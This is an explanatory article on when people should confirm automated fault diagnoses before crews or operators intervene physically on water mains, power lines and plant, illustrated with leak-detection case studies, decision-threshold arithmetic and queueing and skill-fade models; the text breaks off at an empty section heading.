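# Human Confirmation of Automated Fault Diagnoses Before Physical Intervention

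## How an automated diagnosis leads to physical action

Human confirmation of automated fault diagnoses means having a person check monitoring software's report of a failed asset before anyone acts on the asset. Such software is now used on power lines, pipelines, water mains, railways, telecom networks and industrial plant. A fault diagnosis is the software's conclusion about what has failed and where. A physical intervention is the action that follows on the real system, such as sending out a crew, digging up a road, closing a valve or stopping a train. Checking first can prevent a useless trip or a needless loss of service, but a real fault continues to do damage during the check.

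Adoption of the software varies by sector and method. For power grids, *AI-Assisted Fault Detection*, a reference page that Idaho National Laboratory in the United States updated in September 2025, lists faster dispatch of repair crews among the benefits of machine-learning methods. It rates these methods at level 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale: utilities have run pilots and built their own systems, but few have bought commercial ones.

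### A leak on Kincaid Court

A leak under a suburban street near Chicago illustrates every step from sensor to repair. In August 2014, Echologics, a maker of leak-detection equipment, installed acoustic sensors on 79 fire hydrants belonging to the utility Illinois American Water. *Reduction of Non-Revenue Water Through Continuous Acoustic Monitoring* (Hughes and Venkatesh, 2016) describes every leak of the following ten months.

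Each sensor recorded the sound in the pipe at night, when customers draw the least water. It filtered the recording by frequency and compared it with earlier recordings from the same hydrant. A departure from that history is only an anomaly, since a pump or an electrical device can cause one as well as a leak. After detecting an anomaly, the sensor sent a data file to the Echologics office near Toronto, where software retrieved recordings from neighbouring hydrants and correlated them, searching for the same sound in two recordings with a shift in time.

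The software calculates the leak's location from this shift. Suppose two sensors sit a distance L apart on a pipe that carries sound at speed v, and the leak lies a distance d from the nearer one. The noise reaches the nearer sensor after d/v and the farther one after (L − d)/v. The shift is the difference, Δt = (L − 2d)/v, so d = (L − vΔt)/2. The software measures Δt, takes L from the map and calculates v from the size and material of the pipe. Any of these values can be wrong. If the sensors' clocks disagree, or the map omits a length of plastic pipe from an old repair, the software places the leak at the wrong point along the street.

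On a Saturday in September, the software estimated that a leak was 100 feet from one sensor, plus or minus 25 feet. Utility staff confirmed the leak on Monday, when they removed the lid of a nearby storm-sewer manhole and heard running water. The utility then waited to see whether the leak would surface. After twelve days it had not, and about 430,000 gallons had escaped at an estimated 25 gallons a minute. The crew found a three-inch crack in the top of a six-inch iron pipe, 82 feet from the sensor, and repaired it.

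The utility knew by Monday that it had a leak on Kincaid Court, but for the sake of the study it chose not to dig, and that choice caused most of the delay. Diagnosing a fault and deciding to act on it are separate steps, and either can delay a repair. The order of the later steps varies. Water crews normally leave the main running while they dig, because the flow helps them find the hole, and shut it off only for the repair. On a power line, the shut-off tends to come first. FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration) software opens switches around the faulted section and restores power to the rest before a crew arrives.

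### Detection, diagnosis and prediction

Engineers use separate terms for what software can claim about a fault. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines fault detection as determining which faults are present and when. Fault isolation adds the kind of fault and its location, and fault identification adds its size and behaviour over time. From here on, "isolation" has the meaning control-room staff give it, which is physically cutting off a suspect section or machine from the rest of the system. "Diagnosis" covers the kind and location of the fault.

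Detection can fail by raising an alarm on healthy equipment (a false alarm) or by raising none when there is a fault (a miss). The Chicago sensors missed a leak on West Dempster Street that ran for at least five days and iced the road, because the nearest unit had a dead battery. Hughes and Venkatesh count at least 12 such battery failures among the 79 units. Neither a dead sensor nor a working sensor on a sound pipe raises an alarm, so nobody can tell them apart without also monitoring the sensors.

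A diagnosis can be wrong even when the detection is right. *Advances in Leak Prevention to Minimise Unaccounted Water* (Nikoloska, Vitanage and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar programme at Sydney Water. In the suburb of Wahroonga, analysts gave field technicians ten suspect spots to check, and the technicians confirmed five small leaks and one faulty valve. The likely explanations for the other four were noise from a pressure-reducing valve, heavy use (or a private leak) at a large school, a problem on private property that had already been fixed, and a false alarm. In most of these four cases, the sound was probably real but the proposed cause was wrong. Getting the location wrong can do more harm than getting the cause wrong. A crew may dig up the road over undamaged pipe, or an operator may isolate a healthy section, cutting off its customers and leaving the fault connected.

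Sydney Water and the University of Technology Sydney also built a tool that predicts which pipes are most likely to fail, using records of size, material, pressure, soil and past breaks. In tests against recorded failures, the top fifth of the ranking included more than 80% of the failures, and about 80% of the predicted locations were within 200 metres of a real failure. The predictions are accurate enough for deciding where to put sensors, which is how Sydney Water uses them, but far too imprecise for deciding where to dig. A crew that finds a sound pipe has not shown the prediction to be wrong, because the pipe may break next year. Confirmation before a repair therefore makes most sense for detection and diagnosis, which concern the present condition of equipment and can be checked on site.

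### The forms that confirmation takes

The cheapest way to check a diagnosis is a remote test, such as polling a meter or reading a second sensor. The Chicago engineers looked at the flow into the whole system between three and four in the morning, when a sustained rise suggests a hidden leak. A remote test may not need a person. For example, the software ordered the correlation between hydrants by itself.

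Desk checks come next. In a sign-off, a person, usually in a control room, must approve an action before it goes ahead. This suits advisory mode, in which software proposes an action and a person carries it out or releases it. The value of a desk check seems to depend a good deal on what the person can see. In Sydney, the sensor makers' web portals raised many false alarms, often because they did little more than compare noise with a threshold. University analysts therefore screened the recordings every week before any crew went out, checking whether a noise persisted from day to day and listening to the audio. They rejected many alarms and also picked out several sensors that the portals had not flagged, which they could not have done by only approving or rejecting entries on an alarm list. Crews found a leak at every one of those sensors.

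Field verification means inspecting the equipment on site before the main intervention. For a water main, a technician checks the pipe with a portable correlator and a microphone on the road surface. This still requires a dispatch, but of one technician instead of a full crew with an excavator, and it can prevent an unnecessary excavation or isolation.

The check on site can be wrong as well. In Liberty, Pennsylvania, an earlier test site, the software reported a leak between two sensors. Night flow suggested no significant leak. A portable correlator on site also indicated a leak, but for two weeks microphones on the road did not confirm it. In the third week the noise persisted and was growing louder, so the utility agreed to dig. The crack was on the underside of the pipe, in porous soil, and the top of the pipe was dry. Hughes and Venkatesh estimate that the find saved about half a million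 gallons. If the utility had strictly required confirmation from the road microphones before digging, it would have recorded a correct diagnosis as a false alarm.

Under a veto arrangement, the software acts by itself unless a person stops it within a set time. If nobody responds, the action goes ahead, whereas under sign-off it would wait. This difference matters most when the operator is busy with something else, which is likely during a storm or a plant upset.

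Review after the event is too late to affect the case being reviewed, but it establishes whether the diagnosis was right. Without a record of these results, nobody can tell how accurate the alarms are. Sydney Water logs both confirmed leaks and false alarms and uses them to develop a better algorithm. The record is incomplete, though, because alarms that analysts dismiss at their desks are usually never checked in the field.

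A widely used model from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divides the functions that a machine can take over into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and carrying out the action, each of which can be automated to a different degree. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, applied this idea to fault diagnosis in a simulated life-support system. One aid gave a diagnosis and left the rest to the operator. A second also listed actions for the operator to perform, and a third performed them all once the operator had confirmed. An earlier experiment that they discuss went further, using an aid that acted unless the operator vetoed it.

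| Form of confirmation | Where it falls among the four stages | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Remote test | Information acquisition: one more measurement | The first trip and all that follows |
| Desk screening and sign-off | Information analysis, then decision | The first trip and all that follows |
| Field verification | Information acquisition again, by a person on site | Excavation or isolation, but not the first trip |
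| Automatic action with a veto | Between decision and action | The action, if the person reacts in time |
| Review after the event | After the action | Only a repeat of the error |

A person who signs off at the decision stage but relies on the software for acquisition and analysis has no independent grounds for refusing. If the automated recommendation is wrong, the person is likely to act on it anyway, which is called a commission error.

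### Why most alarms can be false

Whether a check is worth making depends first on how often the alarms are right, which people tend to misjudge by intuition. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe the usual measures. The hit rate is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that raise one. The predictive value is the share of alarms that indicate real faults, and it depends on the base rate, meaning how common faults are.

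Take 100,000 assets, of which 1 in 1,000 is faulty, and a detector that catches 95% of faults and flags 1% of healthy assets. There are 100 faulty assets, and the detector flags 95 of them and misses 5. There are 99,900 healthy ones, and it flags 999. That makes 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are real:

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

So even with a false alarm rate of 1%, 91% of alarms are false, because the 1% is a share of healthy assets and the 91% is a share of alarms. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false alarm rate f, the predictive value is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

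A perfect hit rate would raise the predictive value only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to about 49%, and so would a base rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. A prediction tool like Sydney's helps by identifying high-risk pipes, where the base rate is higher. Alarms from sensors around those pipes are more likely to be correct, even though the sensors are no better. Manzey and colleagues consider predictive values below one half to be much more common in real field settings than higher ones.

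Suppose a remote test follows every alarm, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate as the detector but independent errors. The test confirms about 90 of the 95 real faults and about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so the predictive value rises from 8.7% to 90%. If a negative result closes the case, the test adds about 5 missed faults to the 5 the detector missed.

Agreement between two acoustic sensors is not independent evidence of a leak if both are picking up the same pressure valve. Nikoloska and colleagues report that in the Holroyd zone in Sydney, correlation software gave 100% confidence for a spot where crews found no leak, while a broken hydrant visibly leaking onto the road produced no correlation. Most of the consistent correlations clustered around a pressure-reducing valve. The confidence figure presumably measures how well two recordings match, not the chance of finding a leak.

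Sydney's results after desk screening were much better than those in the worked example. Of 72 suspected leaks in five business districts, crews confirmed 52 leaks and 2 main breaks, or 75%. Nikoloska and colleagues do not say what became of the other 18, so 75% is best treated as a minimum. It is also the combined result of the sensors and the analysts' screening. The portals' alarms alone would have had a lower confirmation rate, but we cannot calculate how much lower from the published counts.

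### What each mistake costs

Acting on a false alarm uses crew time that a real fault elsewhere may need. The milder outcome is a wasted dispatch, a visit that finds no fault or none that needed a visit. Excavation and isolation are more serious because customers lose service, workers face risks from traffic, trenches and live equipment, and the work can damage a sound asset. A spurious trip, an automatic shutdown without a real hazard, involves no travel but may still stop a whole plant.

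Waiting also causes harm, because water, gas or power keeps escaping, a crack lengthens, soil washes out from under a road, and people near the fault stay exposed to it. Missing a fault causes the same harm for longer. The predictive value needed to justify acting depends on the ratio of this harm to the harm from an unnecessary intervention, so it differs from one intervention to the next. An alarm that is right one time in eleven may well justify reading a second sensor, but hardly ever digging a trench.

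Confirmation delay, the time spent checking a diagnosis before acting on it, does harm only if the action would otherwise have come sooner. The leak on West Dempster Street surfaced on New Year's Day. Hughes and Venkatesh judge that even a working alarm that day would not have led to an earlier repair, because no crew would have started before the following Monday. A check completed before then would not have delayed the repair. But when a switch can open within seconds of the diagnosis, checking first prolongs the fault by about as long as the check takes.

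## When checking is worth its cost

An operator who receives a diagnosis can act on it at once, ignore it, or check it and act only if the check confirms it. Five quantities determine which choice costs least on average:

- p is the probability that the fault is real.
- F is the cost of acting on healthy equipment, including crew time, lost service and any harm to the asset.
- M is the cost of leaving a real fault until it shows itself in some other way.
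- k is the cost of the check, such as an analyst's time or a technician's trip.
- D is the damage that a real fault does while the check is going on.

The cost of the repair doesn't affect whether checking is worthwhile, because the owner eventually pays it for every real fault. If delay makes the repair more expensive, the extra expense belongs in D or M. The costs F, M, k and D use the same scale, so an hour without supply counts the same whether a needless shutdown or a slow repair caused it.

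### The three-way rule

Acting at once wastes F when the fault is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Ignoring the alarm costs M when the fault is real, so its expected cost is pM. A perfect check always costs k, plus D when the fault is real, so its expected cost is k + pD.

Checking is cheaper than ignoring when k + pD < pM, which means p > k/(M − D). It is cheaper than acting at once when k + pD < (1 − p)F, which means p < (F − k)/(F + D). Checking is therefore the best choice when

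k/(M − D) < p < (F − k)/(F + D)

The operator should ignore the alarm below this band and act without checking above it. If no check is available, acting has a lower expected loss than ignoring the alarm when p > F/(F + M).

This reasoning comes from medicine. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer first described it in 1975 for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the disease. Without a test, the doctor treats when the probability of disease is above a single threshold. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that a test splits this threshold in two. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold and treats at once above the upper one, so the result can change the decision only between them. The usual medical equations account for errors in the test but leave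 out its cost and the harm of waiting for it. For a burst main or a live conductor on the ground, the harm of waiting may be the largest term.

### A worked example

Suppose that a needless excavation costs a water utility 8,000 dollars (F), a real leak left alone costs 40,000 (M), sending a technician to check costs 400 (k), and a real leak does 2,000 of damage during the check (D). With these invented figures, the lower limit is 400/38,000, or about 0.01, and the upper limit is 7,600/10,000, or 0.76. The utility should therefore check an alarm unless it is nearly certain to be false or has more than about a three in four chance of being right.

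If the leak instead does 30,000 of damage during the check, the range of leak probabilities that makes checking worthwhile shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.20. An alarm with a 50% chance of being right would then justify digging immediately. Without a check, the utility should dig when the probability of a leak is above 8,000/48,000, or about 0.17.

The detector in the earlier example had a predictive value of 8.7%. With D at 2,000, ignoring one of its alarms costs 3,480 on average, digging costs about 7,300 and checking costs 574. A positive remote test raised the probability of a real fault to 90%, where digging costs 800 and another check would cost 2,200, so the crew should dig without checking again. Sydney's alarms were right at least 75% of the time after analysts had screened them. At 75% and with these invented costs, a technician's visit before digging would roughly break even.

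The rule applies to each alarm separately, so using an average probability can mislead. If half the alarms have a 95% chance of being right and the other half 5%, treating them as one group with p = 0.5 means checking every alarm, at 1,400 each. An operator who can tell the groups apart should dig at once for the first and check the second, which cuts the average cost to 450. Sorting alarms by how likely they are to be right can therefore save more than a better check would. The software's stated confidence is the obvious basis for sorting, but only tests can show whether it matches how often the alarms are right.

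If a fault is real but lies somewhere else along the street, acting on the diagnosis costs F plus the damage the leak does until somebody finds the right spot. This extra cost makes a check more worthwhile than the simple rule suggests.

The rule also sets a deadline for the check. With p = 0.5, a perfect check is better than digging at once only if D stays below 7,200. That allows just over 14 hours for the check if the leak does 500 of damage an hour, and 72 minutes if it does 6,000 an hour.

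### What the answer is worth

In decision analysis, the value of information is the expected cost of the best choice without a check minus the expected cost with the check. In structural engineering, *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) calculates it over a structure's life by comparing the expected total of inspection, maintenance and failure costs with and without sensor data. The calculation uses simulated readings, so an owner can do it before buying the equipment. *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (2023) describes the same test for a single inspection. Inspecting before maintenance is worthwhile when the classifier's prediction is so uncertain that the value of the information exceeds the price of the inspection.

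In the worked example with D at 2,000, and leaving k aside, the value of a perfect check peaks at 6,333 when p is about 0.17, where digging and ignoring cost the same and the operator has the least reason to prefer either. The value falls to 3,000 at p = 0.5 and to minus 1,000 at p = 0.9. It can be negative because the check delays the repair, and the leak runs during the wait whatever the result. Without such a delay, free information cannot normally have a negative value, because the person who receives it can disregard it.

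### Actions that are easy to undo

If an operator can undo an intervention quickly, acting on a false alarm costs little, so F is small. Suppose the action is closing a valve that serves few customers, and F is 800 instead of 8,000. With k at 400 and D at 2,000, the upper limit of the band falls from 0.76 to 0.14, so even an alarm that is probably false may justify closing the valve before checking. If F is no larger than k, checking first is never worth its cost. If a mistaken shutdown would ruin a production run and cost 200,000, the upper limit rises to 0.99 with the same k and D.

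F includes both the effort of reversing a mistaken action and the loss of service until somebody notices the mistake. An action that is easy to reverse can therefore still have a high F. If a valve is closed by mistake and nobody reviews the alarm over a weekend, F includes a weekend of lost service, even though the valve takes only a minute to operate.

Reversible steps also let the operator combine acting and checking. The operator can isolate the suspect section, then check it, and excavate only if the check confirms the fault. If isolation stops the damage completely, this sequence costs k + (1 − p)R, where R is the cost of isolating a healthy section. It beats checking with the section still in service when p > R/(R + D), which is about 0.03 with R at 800 and D at 30,000. At p = 0.5, isolating and then checking costs 800 on average, compared with 4,000 for digging at once and 15,400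 for checking with the leak still running. Similarly, a desk check can continue while a crew drives to the site, because a dispatcher can recall the crew.

None of this helps if the isolation itself is dangerous or hard to reverse, or if it cuts off something people cannot do without, because F is then high even for the first step.

### When the checker makes mistakes

So far the check has been perfect. A real checker, whether a person or a test, confirms real faults at some rate s below one and wrongly confirms false ones at some rate f above zero. The expected cost becomes

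k + p[sD + (1 − s)M] + (1 − p)fF

The terms in square brackets cover real faults, which cost D if the checker confirms them and the full M if the checker rejects them. The last term covers false alarms that the checker confirms, which still lead to needless excavations.

With p = 0.5, D = 2,000 and a checker who confirms 95% of real faults, the average cost is 3,550 if the checker also approves 30% of false alarms and 4,350 if the checker approves 50%. Digging at once costs an average of 4,000. The break-even point is about 41%, so checking is worth the wait only if the checker rejects more than about 59% of false alarms.

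Wrongly rejected faults matter even more in this example because M is five times F. The 5% of real faults that the checker rejects add 1,000 to the average cost, slightly more than the damage during all the successful checks. If s falls below about 0.86, sign-off costs more than digging at once, even if the checker rejects every false alarm.

| Checker | D | Check when p lies between |
|---|---|---|
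| Perfect | 2,000 | 0.01 and 0.76 |
| s = 0.95, f = 0.3 | 2,000 | 0.07 and 0.55 |
| s = 0.95, f = 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.11 and 0.46 |
| Perfect | 30,000 | 0.04 and 0.20 |
| s = 0.95, f = 0.3 | 30,000 | never |

The last row combines delay and error. When the fault does 30,000 of damage during the wait, a perfect check is still worthwhile for some alarms, but a fairly good human check is not worthwhile for any. The operator should then ignore alarms below 0.17 and act on those above it. Experiments would have to show whether real reviewers have values of s and f near these.

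### Checks that share a source of error

A second check is most useful when its errors have different causes from those of the first. The remote test in the earlier example raised the predictive value to 90% because its errors were independent. Suppose instead that half of the false alarms have a cause that also triggers the test, such as noise from a pressure valve that both acoustic sensors pick up. The test then confirms about 505 of the 999 false alarms instead of 10, and the predictive value reaches only 15%. Even if the common cause accounts for only a tenth of the false alarms, the predictive value is no more than 45%.

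When a broken sensor causes a false diagnosis, a check that rereads that sensor will almost never reject the diagnosis. In the formula, f is then close to one, and the check takes time without reducing needless interventions. The same is true when a control-room operator, however skilled or careful, checks a screen fed by that sensor. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) advises designers to use at least two physically different measurements for critical conditions such as coolant flow or whether a power line is isolated. Voting among several sensors, which safety standards cover at length, has the same weakness if the sensors share a cause of failure.

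Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose using signal detection theory to measure how far two checks overlap. Each checker is scored by d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. If a person and a tool draw on independent evidence, the squares of their scores add up. In the paper's illustration, the person scores 1.645 alone and the tool scores 2.5, so together they should score √(2.71 + 6.25), or 2.99. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this raises detection from 50% for the person alone to 91%. If a real team scores lower than predicted, the person's and tool's evidence overlaps or the person is deferring to the tool. The test cannot separate these two explanations, but the difference hardly matters when deciding whether the check is worth doing.

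### Queues of alarms

A ten-minute check takes ten minutes only if the checker is free. Otherwise the fault also does damage while its alarm waits in line, and D grows. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result for one team and randomly arriving tasks:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here m is the average time per check, ρ is the share of time the team is busy, and c² measures how much check times vary. The first factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Because of the second factor, a few very long investigations can delay everything else, even if the average check is short.

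For example, if one analyst's checks last ten minutes on average, with c² = 1, and leaks do 6,000 of damage an hour, then at three alarms an hour an alarm spends an average of 20 minutes in the system, including the check, and D is 2,000. At 5.4 alarms an hour, the average time rises to 100 minutes and D to 10,000. At 5.8, they reach five hours and 30,000. The two cases in the worked example could therefore be the same control room on a quiet day and a busy one. For alarms with an even chance of being right, the average time reaches the 72-minute deadline at about 5.2 alarms an hour. These averages assume that alarms arrive independently. Storms and plant upsets cause many alarms at once, so waits would be longer then.

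Above six alarms an hour, the analyst never catches up. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the general condition for keeping up, which is that cases must arrive for review more slowly than the reviewers together can clear them. When review capacity runs short, its method allows the software a higher error rate and sends fewer cases to people.

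*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) derives a rule for a system that either lets the software's decision stand or passes the case to an expert. A case should go to the expert when the expected cost of a software error exceeds the cost of the review plus the delay that the case adds for all the others. That delay increases with the backlog, so the threshold for human review should rise as the queue lengthens. The threshold should fall when the software becomes less reliable, provided that the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. Under any rule, if the cases that safety requires a person to see arrive faster, on average, than the staff can handle them, the operator must either break the safety requirement or let the queue grow without end.

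Wang and Rachev test their rule on simulated content moderation and assume that experts make no errors, so their numbers do not apply to pipelines or power lines. That assumption is also doubtful when cases are queuing for review. Bartolucci and Vivo find that reviewers who want to minimise total cost will check fewer cases when they are busy and spend less time on each. A control room that requires sign-off on everything may therefore have worse values of s and f, as well as a higher D, on its busiest days.

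### Raising the alarm threshold instead

An operator who gets too many false alarms can make the detector less sensitive instead of checking its output. This adds no work or delay per alarm, but the detector will miss more real faults.

This comparison of the two approaches uses the earlier population of 100,000 assets, 100 of them faulty, and assumes that the detector's readings follow normal curves of equal width for healthy and faulty assets. With F at 8,000 and M at 40,000, the cheapest threshold gives about 45 false alarms instead of 999, but it catches only 74 faults instead of 95. The other approach keeps the sensitive setting and follows every alarm with the independent remote test, which costs 400 each time.

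| Policy | Total cost, D = 2,000 | Total cost, D = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 4.0 million | 4.0 million |
| Act on every alarm at the sensitive setting | 8.2 million | 8.2 million |
| Act on every alarm at the best threshold | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| Sensitive setting plus remote test | 1.1 million | 3.6 million |

Acting on every alarm from the sensitive detector costs twice as much as having no detector. Confirming alarms first or raising the detector's threshold would each cost far less. Confirmation is cheaper if D is below about 5,300, and a higher threshold is cheaper above that. This comparison assumes that the confirmation test's errors are independent of the detector's. If the two shared a source of error, the higher threshold would become cheaper at a much lower D.

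Very large monitoring systems can hardly rely on thresholds alone. Turyshev considers a proposed one-megawatt data centre in orbit with 100,000 measurement channels, each tested once a second. To keep false alerts from random noise down to one every ten days, each channel would need a limit of about 6.8 standard deviations. A fault that shifts a reading by three standard deviations would cross this limit about once in 13,000 readings, or roughly every four hours if the readings are independent. A limit of four standard deviations would catch the same fault within seconds but produce more than half a million false alerts a day. Turyshev proposes keeping simple hard limits for immediate dangers and, for everything else, requiring that a deviation persist or appear in several measurements. Software can do this kind of confirmation without waiting for a person.

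Which detector to buy also depends on how harmful false alarms and missed faults are relative to each other. Wang, Li and Shi (2026), in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, trained networks on one bearing that had run to failure and tested them on another type of bearing, for which the networks had seen only healthy data. Their method was right in 99.97% of its alarms and caught 71% of the faulty time windows. The closest rival's figures were 92% and 74%. The two methods were almost equal on the usual combined score, at 0.83 and 0.82.

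Wang and colleagues define κ as the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed faulty window, which corresponds to F/M. Their method costs less than the rival when κ is above 0.52, and less than another competitor when κ is above 0.34. In the worked example F/M is 0.2, so the rival with more false alarms would be the better choice. But about two thirds of the test windows were faulty, far more than in any working plant. If only one window in a thousand were faulty, the rival would raise many more false alarms, and the break-even value of κ would fall below 0.001. Wang and colleagues call their analysis illustrative, and note that it leaves out when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms add to the cost.

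*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false alarms a robot monitor can raise before it costs more than it saves, if each alarm stops the robot and restarts its task. Even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure immediately could restart only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts before reaching that point. One real monitor had a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01% but an actual rate of 7.25%. When the same alarms triggered a short recovery movement instead of a restart, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13 because F was lower. These results come from simulation with assumed costs. The simulated failures only ran out of time, whereas an undetected failure in a plant can break something, which would justify more false alarms.

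### Keeping people able to check

The values of s and f can change over the years. Gan and Gan model an organisation that relies on both an automated checker and human expertise and decides how much practice and training to pay for. When the checker improves, additional human skill prevents fewer errors on an ordinary day, so the organisation pays for less practice and training. It does this even though it bears the full cost of errors and foresees the loss of skill.

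Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that uses an automated checker, with chosen parameters rather than data from a real workforce. With the weakest checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest, the organisation keeps no routine practice, and it detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation but only 21.5% at the start of an outage. Retraining starts at once, and after ten periods the gap has narrowed to six percentage points. The evidence they cite from aviation and colonoscopy is consistent with a loss of unaided skill but does not establish the mechanism.

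To apply the cost formula for sign-off to these results, let f be the share of wrong diagnoses that slip through, and assume that checkers object to 5% of sound cases, so s is 0.95. At p = 0.5 and D = 2,000, digging at once costs 4,000. Sign-off with the weak automated checker costs less than that whether the checker works (about 2,900) or fails (about 3,350). With the strong one, sign-off costs about 2,400 while the checker works but about 5,500 when it fails. An operator who plans to fall back on human judgement during a software outage could therefore do worse than by following the original alarms.

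Gan and Gan describe several remedies, including a required minimum level of unaided detection. In their example, a 50% minimum adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the strongest checker and nothing to the others. People must have the skill before the outage begins, because training takes time. If 10% of skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, the organisation must start with 1.37 times the skill it needs.

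They also suggest that checkers should be more suspicious during an outage. If checkers object to 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, error detection at the start of the outage rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. This works where people can safely postpone a case they object to. It would backfire in the leak example, where rejecting a fifth of real faults at 40,000 each would raise the average cost of sign-off to about 7,200.

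### When the inputs are uncertain

A practical objection is that operators rarely know M or p. An owner can look up what a wasted excavation cost, but can only guess what a leak would have cost if nobody had repaired it. Estimating the probability that an alarm is right requires records that many operators do not keep.

But a decision may not need exact values. For a perfect check, the upper limit of the band, (F − k)/(F + D), does not depend on M, so an operator choosing between acting now and checking first can ignore M as long as the check is reliable. M affects only the lower limit, where the alternative to checking is to do nothing.

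Suppose the utility in the worked example knows F and k, but knows only that M is between 10,000 and 200,000 and D is between 500 and 5,000. In the least favourable combination, the lower limit is 400/5,000, or 0.08, and the upper limit is 7,600/13,000, or 0.58. Checking is therefore the best choice for any p between 0.08 and 0.58, whatever the true values of M and D within those ranges. A small record may be enough to show that p is between these limits. If crews followed up 20 similar alarms and found 5 real faults, a 95% confidence interval for p would run from about 0.09 to 0.49. Because that interval is within the limits, 20 properly recorded visits are enough to settle this case, even with a twentyfold uncertainty about M.

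Mistakes close to a threshold also cost little. With the original figures, an operator who checks at p = 0.8, just above the threshold of 0.76, loses 400 compared with digging at once. Ignoring an alarm that has an even chance of being right costs 18,600 more than checking it. Effort to improve estimates should go to alarms whose plausible range includes a large loss.

When a value seems impossible to estimate, engineers can instead solve for the point at which the decision would change. For the checker with s = 0.95 and f = 0.3, at p = 0.5 and D = 2,000, sign-off is better than digging at once only if M is below 58,000. Engineers who cannot estimate M may still agree on whether it is above or below 58,000. In a similar test of their robot result, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the assumed price of time tenfold and found that restarting on one monitor's alarms still cost more than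 never intervening.

Weighing the harms by intuition does not remove the uncertainty. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when doctors would treat suspected tuberculosis. Most doctors said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, but the thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and of the treatment were around 2% to 3%. The doctors' estimates of the individual harms were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when people combine them. Regret may explain part of the gap, since doctors gave more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to one caused by leaving the disease untreated. In one study, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that the participants gave intuitively.

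This may be because doctors weigh the harms badly, or because the calculation omits things they are right to care about, such as pressure on scarce hospital resources. De Rooij and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A control-room operator who expects blame for a needless shutdown, but not for a slow response, is probably also inclined to wait. If the organisation writes down F and M, it at least has to decide whether to count that blame.

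Ranges are much less useful for making the decision when a rare disaster dominates the cost. Suppose the equipment is a gas main, and a real leak left alone has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million explosion. That adds between 50,000 and 500,000 to M. Without a check, the probability that justifies acting falls from 17% to between 8% and 1.5%. A perfect check makes this uncertainty about M almost irrelevant again, but only if the explosion cannot happen during the check. If the chance of an explosion during the check is 1 in 10,000, D rises from 2,000 to 7,000 and the operator should still check up to p = 0.51. If it is 1 in 1,000, D is 52,000 and the operator should act at once above p = 0.13. For such equipment, the most useful number to estimate is the risk of disaster during the check.

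## Tests of diagnostic software

A diagnosis does not need human review if tests show that similar diagnoses, at the same stated confidence, are correct often enough to justify the action that follows. In the worked examples, the required accuracy is about three in four for an excavation and 99 in 100 for a shutdown that would ruin a production run.

Few published tests directly address whether a person should confirm an automated diagnosis before physical intervention. Most report average accuracy on prepared cases, often from a simulator or a test rig. They also show how each method fails, which is useful to know before anyone acts on its diagnoses without checking them.

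### Limit checks

The simplest method raises an alarm when a reading crosses a fixed limit. It is always clear which reading set off the alarm, but the underlying fault may not be, because an overheating bearing and a broken temperature sensor can produce the same alarm.

Factories that monitor vibration in rotating machines rely heavily on limits that analysts set for each component. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* that these monitoring systems catch most faults, but that fewer than 20% of their alarms are informative. Faulty cables and sensors are the main cause of false alarms.

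Rules that combine several readings can diagnose faults much more accurately than fixed limits. Narisetty, Kattamanchi and Kore (2026), in *Onnes*, compared diagnostic methods on a simulated dilution refrigerator, the machine that cools a quantum processor to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Three of the simulator's five faults (a helium leak, a blockage and heat entering along the wiring) warm the refrigerator in much the same way but affect flow and pressure differently. Fixed limits identified the right condition in 24.5% of 200 test cases. Rules based on the physics, for example that a leak lowers the flow and raises the pressure in the vacuum chamber, were right in 91.5%.

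But when Narisetty and colleagues added 20% noise to the sensor readings, the physics rules' F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.10, while a trained classifier still scored 0.70. The F1 score combines missed and wrong diagnoses on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who lets such rules act without human confirmation therefore needs a separate way to notice when the sensors have deteriorated.

### Residuals between a model and the sensors

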